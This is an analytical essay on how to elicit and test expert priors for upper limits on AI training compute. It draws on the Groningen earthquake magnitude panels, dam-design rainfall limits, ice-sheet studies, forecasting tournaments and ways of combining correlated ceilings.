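The maximum magnitude matters more for earthquakes that people cause. Gas production in the Groningen field in the Netherlands began in 1963, and since 1991 it has set off many small earthquakes by compacting the rock that held the gas. The largest struck near the village of Huizinge in August 2012, with a magnitude of 3.6 on the local scale and 3.5 on the scale defined above.

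The Dutch meteorological institute, KNMI, raised its estimate of the maximum magnitude from 3.3 in 1995 to 3.8 in 1998 and 3.9 in 2004. The Huizinge earthquake exceeded the first of these estimates. Five months after that earthquake, KNMI (2013) concluded that earthquake statistics could not determine a maximum for the field and that the recorded magnitudes showed no sign of one. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they fit an S-curve to growth that has not yet slowed.

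The field's operator, NAM, initially used a physical bound of magnitude 6.5, which it calculated by assuming that a single earthquake would release all the strain energy from the compaction of the whole field. Such an earthquake would have about 30,000 times the moment of the Huizinge earthquake. The bound was very cautious, because only a small part of the compaction had ever been released as earthquakes. This caution did no harm at first, since smaller earthquakes dominated the calculated risk. Once the calculations covered rarer events and longer periods, NAM wanted a distribution that reflected the uncertainty.

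According to NAM's *Report on Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes in the Groningen Field*, 36 independent experts met in Amsterdam in March 2016. *Comment on "The Maximum Possible and the Maximum Expected Earthquake Magnitude"* (Bommer and van Elk, 2017) describes the procedure, which followed the principles of the US Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). *Updated Mmax Distributions for Seismic Hazard Analyses of Nuclear Facilities* notes that the same process produced the earthquake model for nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States.

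SSHAC separates people who argue for an answer from people who judge the arguments. At the three-day workshop, "resource experts" presented facts about the field. "Proponent experts", who had all received the same data beforehand, argued for particular models or values. A small panel of specialists in maximum magnitudes and induced earthquakes questioned them. Kevin Coppersmith, a member of the original SSHAC committee, chaired the panel, which then built the distribution itself. It had to represent the "center, body and range" of technically defensible interpretations, so it did not simply average the proponents' answers.

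Nobody tested the panel on seed questions, which are not part of the SSHAC process. The panel's authority rests on the members' experience, the quality of the discussion and the written reasons for each choice.

The panel expressed its view as a logic tree, a diagram that splits a problem into successive questions and gives each possible answer a weight. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the probability of the value at its end. The main division was between earthquakes that stay largely within the gas reservoir and larger ones that begin there but spread into the surrounding rock, where they release natural stress. Bommer and van Elk summarise the resulting distribution with three values:

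| Maximum magnitude | Weight | Seismic moment compared with the 2012 earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 43.0% | 16 times |
| 5.2 | 46.1% | 350 times |
| 6.6 | 10.9% | 45,000 times |

The weighted average is about 5.0, well below the old value of 6.5. The three values were chosen to reproduce the average and spread of the panel's distribution, so its full range is wider than 4.3 to 6.6. Even between magnitudes 4.3 and 6.6, the seismic moment differs by a factor of 2,800. Two of the proponents, Gert Zöller and Matthias Holschneider, had derived a maximum from the earthquake record alone. Their value was close to the peak of the panel's distribution, but the panel thought the true uncertainty was much greater than their method implied.

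### The revision of 2022

A second workshop, held over five days in June 2022, led a panel to lower the distribution. TNO (2022), the Dutch research organisation that runs the official risk model, gives two reasons. Many of the experts had shown that ruptures would have difficulty spreading out of the reservoir. The panel also decided that no other field with induced earthquakes was similar enough to Groningen for comparison, which removed another branch of evidence from the tree.

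Reviewers disagreed about the quality of this work. TNO thought the shift to lower values was justified but complained that the panel's report didn't explain how the new evidence led to the new weights, or what the workshop participants had contributed to them. It judged the scientific basis weaker than in 2016. Advising the Dutch government in *KEM subpanel advice on the TNO report*, Bard, Cotton and colleagues (2022) called the exercise an elicitation "of the highest quality" and wanted TNO to adopt the distribution unchanged. Several of these advisers had attended the workshop and agreed with its conclusions, so their approval is not entirely independent.

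TNO's complaint seems the more important one for anyone who wants to reuse the result. A reader who agrees that the distribution should move down still can't check how far. The Groningen panel had far more resources than Forethought, but its result has the same weakness as Forethought's seven ranges for software. Even when the discussion is good, a panel still needs to record why a weight changed from one number to another.

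TNO nevertheless provisionally recommended the new distribution, and the official risk analysis, TNO's *Publieke seismische dreigings- en risicoanalyse Groningen gasveld 2023* (2023), used it. In *Estimating the maximum magnitude of induced earthquakes in the Groningen gas field* (2024), Bommer, van Elk and Zoback argue that the distribution is still too high, mainly because it gives too much weight to large earthquakes outside the reservoir. In *Comment on "Estimating the Maximum Magnitude of Induced Earthquakes"* (2025), Vlek says they have good reasons but calls their timing and authorship "remarkable". Van Elk had worked for NAM, and NAM had partly funded Bommer's research on the field. An AI panel would have a similar problem, since many of the people who know most about chips and training runs work for companies with an interest in the answer.

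The estimates first rose as earthquakes occurred, then jumped to a physical bound, and have since fallen as geologists debated where ruptures can spread. The later changes came from new analysis rather than from earthquakes that tested the limit. No earthquake has come close to the values the panels considered, and probably none will, because the government closed the field in October 2023.

### How a model can bypass its own ceiling

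The first panel's distribution had little effect while it was in use, because NAM's model also contained a "taper", a curve that makes large earthquakes rarer than the Gutenberg–Richter rule predicts, even at magnitudes well below the maximum. The version with a taper had 80% of the weight in the logic tree. TNO found that this effectively bypassed any distribution for the maximum, because the taper had already removed most of the large earthquakes. The data could not show where the taper should begin, or even whether it existed.

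Bard and colleagues add that using both the maximum and the taper could count the same physical limit twice and so underestimate the rate of large earthquakes. The experts in 2022 had considered the maximum largely without regard to the taper. The 2023 analysis left the taper out.

The same thing can easily happen in an AI forecast. In *GATE*, for example, growth in software efficiency slows from the first year, long before efficiency reaches its ceiling. An expert who gives a low ceiling because progress will "get harder and harder" may already have included that slowdown, and the model then applies it again. The organiser should tell the experts what path to the ceiling the model assumes, and check how much the output changes when only the ceiling moves, because eliciting the ceiling carefully is wasted effort if the path has already stopped growth.

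### Weights mistaken for predictions

In the 2016 distribution, the maximum magnitudes of 5.2 and 6.6 together have a weight of 57%. This means that the panel thought the field was probably capable of an earthquake of that size, not that one had a 57% chance of happening. With the revised distribution, TNO put the chance of an earthquake of magnitude 4.0 or more at 1.49% for the first year after closure.

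Bommer and Verdon believe this confusion has affected policy. They say a key reason for closing Groningen was that nobody could exclude a magnitude of 5 or more. Yet the European hazard model gives maxima of 6.3, 6.6 and 6.9 for natural earthquakes in the same region, and they know of no public concern about these. In England, the regulator asked for a maximum after a fracking site produced a magnitude 2.9 earthquake. The British Geological Survey gave a single value, 6.5, from a model of natural earthquakes. Bommer and Verdon say the regulator treated this as the size of earthquake that fracking might cause.

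They propose splitting the question in a logic tree, with experts judging first whether the operation can set off natural earthquakes at all, and then how large those might be. One tree for a Canadian fracking site gave 70% of the weight to maxima no more than 0.6 magnitude units above the largest earthquake so far, but kept a branch at magnitude 6.5. Similarly, an AI expert could be asked first whether a shortage will bind and then at what level. Splitting the question lets readers see whether an expert gave a high number because they think the event is likely or only because they were unwilling to exclude it.

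Bommer and Verdon also want a strong technical justification for including very large values, since regulators will act on them. That could prevent needless alarm, but it is risky for a prior. If analysts leave out high values because readers may misinterpret them, the distribution no longer represents what the experts believe. For AI, it would be better to report the chance that the ceiling is above 10^31 FLOP separately from the chance that anyone will train a model that large by a given year.

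Unlike natural earthquakes, Groningen resembles AI in that people were changing the system while experts studied it. Vlek stresses that the maximum earthquake comes from a changing source, and gas extraction altered the pressure in the reservoir every year. But AI developers are trying to make training runs larger, while operators of such sites try to keep earthquakes small, often under rules that require them to slow down or stop when the ground begins to shake.

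The pace of revision also differs between earthquake research and AI. Six years passed between the two panels. The KEM sub-panel (2025) recommended a similar expert process for the rest of Groningen's earthquake model, to finish by the end of 2026, and suggested checking for important new research about every three years after that. That interval may suit a closed gas field, but Villalobos and colleagues revised their estimate of when text would run out after only two years.

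### Probable maximum precipitation

For more than 75 years, dam engineers have used an upper limit on rainfall called probable maximum precipitation (PMP), traditionally defined as the greatest depth of rain physically possible over a given area and duration. Engineers have used it to design nuclear plants and many of the more than 16,000 US dams whose failure would probably kill people. The National Academies' *Modernizing Probable Maximum Precipitation Estimation* (2024) describes how engineers calculate PMP and recommends abandoning the idea of a strict limit.

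The calculation starts from a catalogue of extreme storms and has three main steps:

1. The analyst decides where else each storm could have happened. This is called transposition.
2. The analyst multiplies the rainfall by the ratio of the most water vapour the air could have held at the storm's location to the amount it actually held.
3. In mountains, the analyst multiplies by the ratio of a rare rainfall at the new site, often one expected once in 100 years, to the same measure at the original site.

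As an invented example, suppose a storm dropped 500 mm of rain from air that held 50 mm of water but could have held 60 mm. The second step gives 500 × 60/50 = 600 mm. If the 100-year rainfall is 200 mm where the storm occurred and 180 mm at the dam, the third step gives 600 × 180/200 = 540 mm. The analyst repeats this for every storm that could have happened at the dam and bases the limit on the largest results.

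The method depends heavily on judgement and luck, although it looks physical. The first step, which usually affects the answer most, rests on the analyst's opinion about where a storm could occur. Much of the estimate for the eastern United States depends on how far analysts are willing to move a single storm, which struck Smethport, Pennsylvania, in July 1942. It dropped 780 mm in four and a half hours, as measured in a mason jar. The area had no ordinary rain gauges, so surveyors collected more than 400 measurements from buckets and other containers.

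Three US storms that set world rainfall records date from 1935, 1942 and 1947, when federal dam builders were paying for storm surveys. Other storms may have been as heavy but gone unmeasured. Analysts can't tell from these records how many storms are missing, so they can't calculate the uncertainty of a rainfall limit estimated from them.

The second step assumes that rainfall rises in proportion to the water in the air, which neither observations nor models have supported. The National Academies consider this assumption a plausible engineering safety factor without a solid scientific basis. The traditional method also has no procedure for including climate change, which may well make extreme rainfall heavier.

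The committee found no compelling physical or statistical case that rainfall has an upper bound. Storms have exceeded estimates of probable maximum precipitation (PMP), which could not have happened if those estimates were true physical maximums. Most of the analysts who made the estimates were not tested on anything like seed questions, but their estimates were tested by actual storms.

Even so, the National Academies call PMP a successful engineering standard because floods beyond the design level have rarely caused failures. A rainfall estimate can be a good basis for designing dams without being a physical limit, as long as storms seldom exceed it. Similarly, a "conservative" ceiling on AI may serve a planner well and still be wrong as a probability distribution.

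### A small chance of exceedance instead of a bound

The committee recommends redefining PMP as a depth of rain with "an extremely low annual probability of being exceeded" in a specified climate period. PMP would then be a very high quantile of the yearly maximum rainfall. The definition would no longer assume that rainfall has an upper bound, and the PMP value could change with the climate.

Under the new definition, scientists estimate how likely each depth of rain is, and public agencies decide what probability is low enough for a dam or a nuclear plant. The old definition combined these two questions. Rough assessments suggest that the yearly chance of rainfall exceeding existing PMP values ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 million, so dams built to the same nominal standard may offer very different protection.

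The choice of probability has large consequences. If 16,000 dams each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of an exceedance each year, and every exceedance destroys a dam, the expected number of failures is 1.6 a year, which the committee thinks society would probably not accept. At 1 in 10 million, the expected rate is one failure in about 600 years. A single dam with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 has only a 0.7% chance of an exceedance in 75 years, so the danger is much easier to see across all the dams than at any one of them.

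Rainfall records cover 10 to 100 years, far too short to measure such rare events directly. The committee hopes that within a decade scientists will be able to run detailed climate models many times and count how often the simulated rain exceeds each depth. Until then, it recommends improving the storm catalogue and the existing method. A 1994 study for the National Academies had already raised many of the same problems, so the strict bound stayed in use for three decades after scientists knew its weaknesses.

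Forecasters could make the same change for AI ceilings. Forethought's uniform distribution for software ruled out any limit beyond 16 orders of magnitude. Like the old PMP, that is a strict bound based on judgement. Asking "what level has only a 5% chance of being too low?" would have avoided claiming certainty about a number that Forethought considered rough.

The question still needs explicit assumptions about money, as in the earlier example about text, and a date. The date serves the same purpose as the "specified climate period" in the new definition of PMP.

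However, AI forecasters cannot copy dam engineers' use of very small probabilities. The engineers hope to estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance by simulating a physical system whose basic laws they know. No comparable simulator exists for future chips or training methods, so the figure would have to come from experts, and O'Hagan's taxi experiment suggests that people can hardly distinguish "95% sure" from "almost sure". A panel can directly judge chances of exceedance down to about 5%. For smaller chances, the forecaster has to try several shapes for the distribution's tail and report how much the results change.

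### Ice sheets and the limits of testing

In 2019, Jonathan Bamber and colleagues published a study of how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets could add to sea level. Unlike the researchers who ran the Groningen panels, they used Roger Cooke's classical model to test their 20 experts, with 16 seed questions. The study shows that researchers can write test questions even for a subject with large and poorly understood extremes. Cooke and colleagues report that people in such studies often spend more time agreeing on the best set of questions than writing them.

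The scores did not clearly identify the best experts. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 of the 16 questions, twelve experts never got any weight, and seven of the other eight got all of it with some sets and none with others. This is a serious problem for an upper limit, because when one expert has all the weight, that expert's 95% quantile becomes the panel's. Dropping three questions about other matters could therefore change the panel's estimate of the worst case.

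Sixteen questions also provide little evidence about the upper tail itself. An expert whose 95% quantiles are exactly right should see 0.8 true answers above them on average, and has a 44% chance of seeing none. A second expert whose 95% quantiles are really 90% quantiles will be surprised on the high side twice as often as stated, but still has a 19% chance of seeing none. Seeing none is only 2.4 times as likely for the first expert as for the second, so the test barely distinguishes them.

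Experts in the classical model give no quantile higher than the 95%, and Cooke's rule for extending the range sets the rest of the upper tail. Seed questions can therefore identify experts whose ranges are generally far too narrow, but they can't show that an expert's 99% quantile is right. A study would need about 100 questions to expect even one true answer above that quantile.

With ice sheets, as with AI ceilings, experts can disagree about mechanisms as well as numbers, such as whether part of an ice sheet could become unstable. But the ice follows the same physical laws whatever the experts conclude. Warming does depend on human choices, but a study can account for this by asking for separate estimates at different temperatures.

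An AI panel could try the same approach by asking separately about different levels of investment. This would help with limits set by cost, but less with limits that an invention could remove. A developer that expects to run out of human text will pay researchers to find substitutes, and it will pay more if the estimate of a nearby ceiling is more convincing. The experts therefore have to judge how hard people will try to get past the limit and how likely they are to succeed, and the earthquake and storm records contain nothing comparable.

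## Which questions could test experts on AI ceilings

Weighting experts by performance requires seed questions that resemble the target, but few AI forecasts have resolved so far. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists this shortage among the field's main weaknesses. Two large forecasting projects asked people about computing power, spending or electricity, and their results help in choosing better questions.

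### What a 2022 tournament predicted about compute

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Eighty were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts on AI or on other threats to humanity. They exchanged written arguments in teams and gave five quantiles for each quantity. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares forecasts on three of the questions with the inputs to Ajeya Cotra's model.

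One question was how much the computing for the largest AI experiment would cost. For the end of 2024, the superforecasters' median was $35 million and the experts' was $60 million. For 2030, according to a reader's comment on *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, the median was $100 million and the 95% quantile was $250 million. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost $490 million, almost twice that 95% quantile and more than five years early. Hadshar calculated that the superforecasters expected spending to double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. That implies a median of about $300 million for 2050, which is also below Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

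Several reasons for low forecasts were claims about ceilings. Some teams thought costs had settled at about $10 million, that a shortage of text would keep models small, or that nobody would train for more than a few months. Some mentioned physical limits and rare materials when forecasting chip prices. People who gave higher forecasts usually started from what technology companies or governments could afford, while those who gave low forecasts multiplied current costs by a modest factor.

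These errors greatly affect a model's forecasts. With the superforecasters' medians as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, compared with her own 2050. The largest single cause of the difference was the slow growth in spending that the superforecasters predicted. Hadshar found that the median in an Epoch AI model moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. But only five or six AI specialists answered the compute questions, so the results can't show how well a panel of chip or data-centre engineers would do.

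How far the 2024 forecasts missed depends on which cost estimate is used. Epoch AI puts Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, from July 2024, at $50 million. Visual Capitalist's *Charted*, which reproduces figures from the 2025 AI Index, gives $170 million. The superforecasters' 95% quantile was $70 million, so their range includes Epoch AI's estimate but falls far short of the $170 million figure. For Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the two sources differ by a factor of six. A seed question about cost therefore has to name its source and method in advance, because the organiser's choice of either one afterwards could determine which experts get the weight.

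Forecasters did better on a similar question, Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*. The crowd's median was $128 million, the middle half of its distribution ran from $60 million to $214 million, and the answer was $178 million. Metaculus lets people revise their forecasts while a question is open, so forecasters probably did better partly because they had later information.

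### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known answers. The table shows the main surprises.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% probability | 21.4% probability |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
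| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Hydrogen made with renewable electricity, $7.50 per kg in 2024 | Median $4.50 | Median $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from air, 0.01 million tonnes in 2024 | Median 0.32 | Median 0.60 |

The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in all six cases, so they were closer on AI, where progress was fast, and further off on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. A seed set of only AI successes could therefore reward general optimism about technology. It should also include some quantities that tend to disappoint, such as construction schedules.

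Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of the group's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but did not clearly beat extending the trend.

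The Forecasting Research Institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, which suggests that weighting these people by short-run accuracy would have changed the group's typical long-run view very little. Nobody can tell yet whether accurate short-run forecasters are also better at long-run forecasting, because the long-run answers aren't known. More of the questions resolve in 2030, when the institute can test whether people who did well over two years also did well over eight.

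### The newer expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry, superforecasters and others. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a wave that ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. In one question, respondents forecast the world's total capacity of hyperscale data centres (sites of 100 megawatts or more). The International Energy Agency (IEA) had put it at 36 gigawatts in 2024. For the end of 2030, the experts' median was 92 gigawatts, the superforecasters' 86 and the public's 83. The IEA's projections ran from 62 to 108.

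The experts' median implies growth of 17% a year. According to *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA (Kauf, 2026), data centres' electricity demand also grew 17% in 2025. This is only a rough check, because it covers consumption at all data centres, not the capacity of the large ones. LEAP's earliest capacity question is about the end of 2026, so none of its capacity questions has resolved yet.

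An expert could be right about hyperscale capacity but badly wrong about AI. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months, based on satellite tracking. Yet the IEA's forecast of total demand in 2030 barely changed, rising from 945 to 950 terawatt-hours. *The IEA Weighs in* notes that the main revision was a cut to the near-term high scenario, because of physical constraints on construction that the agency expects to ease later.

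Seed questions should avoid tests with so few problems that two extra successes can make a forecast look four years too slow. The panel's median expert also expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five solved, and a reader pointed out that four earlier models had solved three between them.

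### Ten candidate questions

Public data on chips and data centres have improved a lot since 2022. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a database that tracks large sites through satellite images and permits. A second database covers chip sales. It converts the computing power of different chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100 processor, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

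The questions below are for a panel that meets in January 2027. The first four will already have answers by then, so the experts must respond without looking them up. The other six resolve later.

| Quantity | Unit | Date | Source of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of the TPUs, Google's AI chips, that Broadcom shipped | Million H100 equivalents | Third quarter of 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Growth in the world's data-centre electricity demand | Per cent | 2025 | IEA |
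| Best energy efficiency on the Green500 list of supercomputers | Billion FLOP per joule | November 2026 | Green500 |
| Largest disclosed training dataset of any language model released that year | Trillion tokens | 2026 | Epoch AI's database of models |
| Capacity of hyperscale data centres | Gigawatts | End of 2026 | IEA |
| Power of the largest AI data centre | Megawatts | End of 2027 | Epoch AI |
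| Power in operation at xAI's Colossus 2 site | Megawatts | End of 2027 | Epoch AI |
| TSMC's capacity for advanced packaging | Wafers a month | June 2027 | A market-research firm named in advance |
| High-bandwidth memory shipped by all makers | Billion gigabits | First half of 2027 | A market-research firm named in advance |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies, relative to their operating cash flow | Per cent | Second quarter of 2027 | Company accounts |

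The first question is harder than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter, to 2 million H100 equivalents. New computing capacity worldwide was doubling only every nine months, or growing 26% a quarter, so an expert who applied that trend to Broadcom would have guessed far too low. This answer is now public, but an organiser could ask about a later quarter instead.

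The question about the largest data centre comes closest to a ceiling set by supply. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the record holder in November was Amazon's site for Anthropic at New Carlisle, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that the record had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If it kept growing at that pace from New Carlisle's level, it would reach about 2,700 megawatts by the end of 2027. But the largest site in the database, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, will have only 2,263 megawatts when it is finished, which Epoch AI expects in the second quarter of 2028. An expert has to judge whether the trend will slow or somebody will build faster than planned.

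Colossus 2 is on the list because building projects often run late. It had about 946 megawatts in November, and Epoch AI expects it to reach 1,531 on completion in 2027. This question overlaps with the one about the largest site, so an organiser with a longer list might keep only one.

The last question is about money. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. Once spending exceeds cash flow, the companies have to borrow, raise new capital or draw on savings. A chip engineer may do badly on this question and well on the others, which is useful to know if the panel also has to estimate a ceiling set by cost.

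Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers work from satellite images, permits and company statements. Their estimates of a site's power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For New Carlisle that means roughly 740 to 1,450 megawatts, so Colossus 2 may actually be the larger site. The organiser should ask experts for the figure in a saved copy of the database and tell them about the measurement error. Otherwise, an expert who knows a site better than Epoch AI does could be given less weight because of it.

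The Green500 ranks machines on 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training uses far fewer bits per number, so the Green500 question tests only a related kind of efficiency. Many leading developers keep their datasets secret, so the dataset question can cover only those who publish. There is no free official count for packaging and memory, and market-research firms may disagree on the figures.

Most of these answers depend on AI investment, so an organiser could add questions on physics, materials or older technologies, whose answers depend little on it. People who help compile a database need different questions from the rest of the panel, and in this field they are among the obvious experts to invite.

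The list leaves out the cost of the largest training run, although Epoch AI once projected that it would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued. This cost would make a good question if the organiser first specified how to calculate it.

### Whether skill carries over to a distant limit

Good scores on these questions would show that an expert gives ranges of sensible width for quantities a year or so away. But short-run questions also favour people who extend trends. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. A year later, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The two measures differ slightly, but someone who extended the first trend for 18 months would have expected fourfold growth, while the second gives almost sixfold.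 That error is small compared with the tournament's errors on spending. However, a high score for extending trends is no evidence that an expert can tell when a trend will end, which is what estimating a ceiling requires. Weighting panellists by performance could even favour those who never expect any limit to bind.

One remedy is to ask about periods when growth changed. According to Epoch AI, additions of AI computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year after that. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have been nearly six times too high. Experts already know about this slowdown, so an organiser would need less familiar examples. The organiser could show experts the early record of an older technology, without naming it, and ask them to estimate the level it reached 20 years later. That would test long-range judgement without a 20-year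 wait, though the experts couldn't use what they know about chips.

Organisers can also ask experts to forecast the same quantity six months, two years and five years ahead, to check whether their ranges widen quickly enough with distance. The short-term questions resolve in time to set each expert's weight, and the later ones can be used to test those weights. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for forecasting tournaments on long-run dangers, also includes strict scoring of short-term forecasts.

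### Past predictions of limits in computing

Optical lithography is the best-known case of a limit that kept moving. Chipmakers use it to print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask and a lens. In a 1995 study, the economist Rebecca Henderson examined why the method had outlived repeated predictions of its end. The smallest feature it can print is roughly

k₁ × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ covers the rest of the process, including the light-sensitive coating on the chip. A machine of the late 1970s might have had a wavelength of 436 nanometres, an NA of 0.28 and a k₁ of 0.8, which gives about 1,250 nanometres. Many specialists expected the method to fail somewhere near 1,000.

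Henderson found that such forecasts had treated lenses, coatings and users' needs as more fixed than they were. By the late 2000s, chipmakers used light of 193 nanometres, an NA of 1.35 and a k₁ of about 0.28, which gives a resolution of 40 nanometres. The wavelength improved resolution by a factor of 2.3, the lens by 4.8 and the rest of the process by 2.9, or about 31 in total. Engineers put water between the lens and the chip because an NA above 1 is impossible in air. The formula was right, but engineers later improved on the values that the forecasters had put into it.

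A forecast of clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second, erred in the other direction. In 2001 the semiconductor industry's joint roadmap projected nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016. Fast desktop processors in 2016 ran at a little over 4 gigahertz, so the roadmap was too high by a factor of six or seven. Heat had stopped the rise in the mid-2000s. Despite this ceiling on clock speed, total computing power, which most users cared about, kept growing because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip.

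These two cases don't give a usable base rate. Suppose a forecaster starts with no view about what share of predictions of future technology are too low, and then sees one that was too low and one that was too high. The forecaster's 90% range for that share still runs from about 14% to 86%. The cases are also famous because they were surprising, so even a longer list of such stories would be a biased sample.

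The old industry roadmaps could provide a better sample. Their tables marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing. Each red entry was a dated warning of a possible limit, written before anyone knew the outcome. A researcher could count how many of these targets the industry met on time, late or never. A forecaster could defend the result as a base rate, though it would still apply mainly to limits a few years away that a whole industry was working to overcome. For now, the two cases are more useful as interview prompts. The facilitator can ask what the expert is holding fixed, as in lithography, and whether a different limit might stop growth first, as heat did for clock speeds.

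### Forecasters and AI systems on the panel

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts and treat it as an open question who should supply the estimates for AI risk models. They discuss specialists, skilled forecasters and language models that play the part of experts. They consider specialists the most valid source, but few people know both a technical field and AI well. Workshop participants doubted whether general forecasters could judge very technical questions. The tournament gives that doubt some support, since superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress, though the two groups did about equally well overall.

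The workshop was about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, for which validation is especially hard because the worst events have never happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model separately, for example by checking an estimate against a controlled trial of how much an AI system helps novice hackers. Validation is easier for forecasters of AI ceilings because, although they can't observe the ceiling either, they get new figures on chip sales, power and spending every few months.

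AI systems could also serve on a panel. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) found that the best language models did about as well as the median of the general public's forecasts. In contests run by Metaculus, the best AI systems trailed professional forecasters by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth. Neither the improvement nor the fourth-quarter gap was statistically significant. These results are two years old, so they are weak evidence about current systems. The contests also use questions that resolve soon, so it is unclear, as it is for people, whether skill on them carries over to estimates of distant limits.

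Supplying a prior is a different task from predicting near-term events, and Jackson and colleagues review several studies of it. Capstick and colleagues used a language model to write priors for simple statistical models, and a human expert could add knowledge in ordinary language. They tested the method on well-defined tasks such as clinical prediction, whereas an AI ceiling is much vaguer. Selby and colleagues found that language models can give informative priors, but that different models disagree and do better on subjects that are common in their training data. A third study, on cyber risk, produced coherent and plausible estimates but did not show that they were accurate.

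Seed questions for an AI system must resolve after its training data ends, because otherwise it may have memorised the answers. A system with web access can also look up anything already published. That could rule out the first four questions in the set above, leaving only six. However, a language model can answer hundreds of questions in an afternoon, so an organiser could score it on far more than any human panel would tolerate. Several hundred questions would make it possible to test even its 99% quantiles. But developers replace their models every few months, so the version tested may be out of date by the time the answers arrive.

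AI systems are also poor substitutes for independent experts. Most were trained on the same public estimates, many of them from Epoch AI, and ten copies of one model provide almost no more information than one copy. Yet in an equally weighted linear pool, ten copies would get twice the weight of five engineers. To avoid this, an organiser could give all the AI systems together a fixed share of the weight, such as one panellist's, and raise it only if they do well on new questions. Human panellists should give their first estimates without consulting a language model, or the panel may count the same source several times.

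## Combining several ceilings and updating them as evidence arrives

Expert estimates for text, electricity, chips and money give a forecaster a separate prior for each limit. Training runs stop growing at whichever limit they reach first, so the ceiling in the forecasting model is the lowest of these limits. The prior for that ceiling depends on the individual priors and on how closely the limits are linked.

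### The lowest of several ceilings

A run of x FLOP is possible only if every ceiling is above x. If the n ceilings are independent, the probabilities multiply:

P(lowest > x) = P(K₁ > x) × P(K₂ > x) × … × P(Kₙ > x)

If four independent ceilings have the same median, the lowest exceeds that median with probability (1/2)⁴, or 1/16. If the four always move together, they are all above the median or all below it, so the probability is 1/2.

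In the table, the exponent of each of four ceilings follows a bell curve. Each ceiling has a median of 10^30 FLOP, a 10% quantile of 10^28 and a 90% quantile of 10^32.

| Link between the four ceilings | Median of the lowest | Chance that the lowest exceeds 10^30 | Chance that it exceeds 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10^28.4 | 6% | 0.01% |
| Correlation of 0.5 between each pair | 10^28.9 | 20% | 0.9% |
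| Move together completely | 10^30 | 50% | 10% |

If the ceilings are independent, the median of the lowest one is 1/36 of each ceiling's own median. A forecaster who uses only the ceiling with the lowest median will be too optimistic, unless the ceilings are strongly correlated or one is far below the rest. Correlation matters most for high values, where it changes the result by a factor of 1,000.

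The same calculation works for the 80% intervals that Epoch AI gave for the largest training run possible in 2030. If the exponents follow bell curves, the chance that a limit allows 2 × 10^29 FLOP is 50% for electricity, 80% for chips, 82% for data and over 99.9% for latency. The chance that all four allow it is 32% if they are independent and 50% if they are perfectly correlated. So even if each interval is right, the probability that the run is possible depends on the correlations between the limits, which Epoch AI chose by judgement.

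### Asking about links between ceilings

Cooke and Goossens say that analysts usually assume independence and that this is usually wrong, sometimes seriously. A common remedy is to ask the expert about one quantity given a high value of another. Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, a manual that grew out of a European and American study of nuclear accidents, give a standard wording. For ceilings it would be:

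> Suppose the electricity limit turns out to be above your median for it. What is the probability that the chip limit is also above your median for it?

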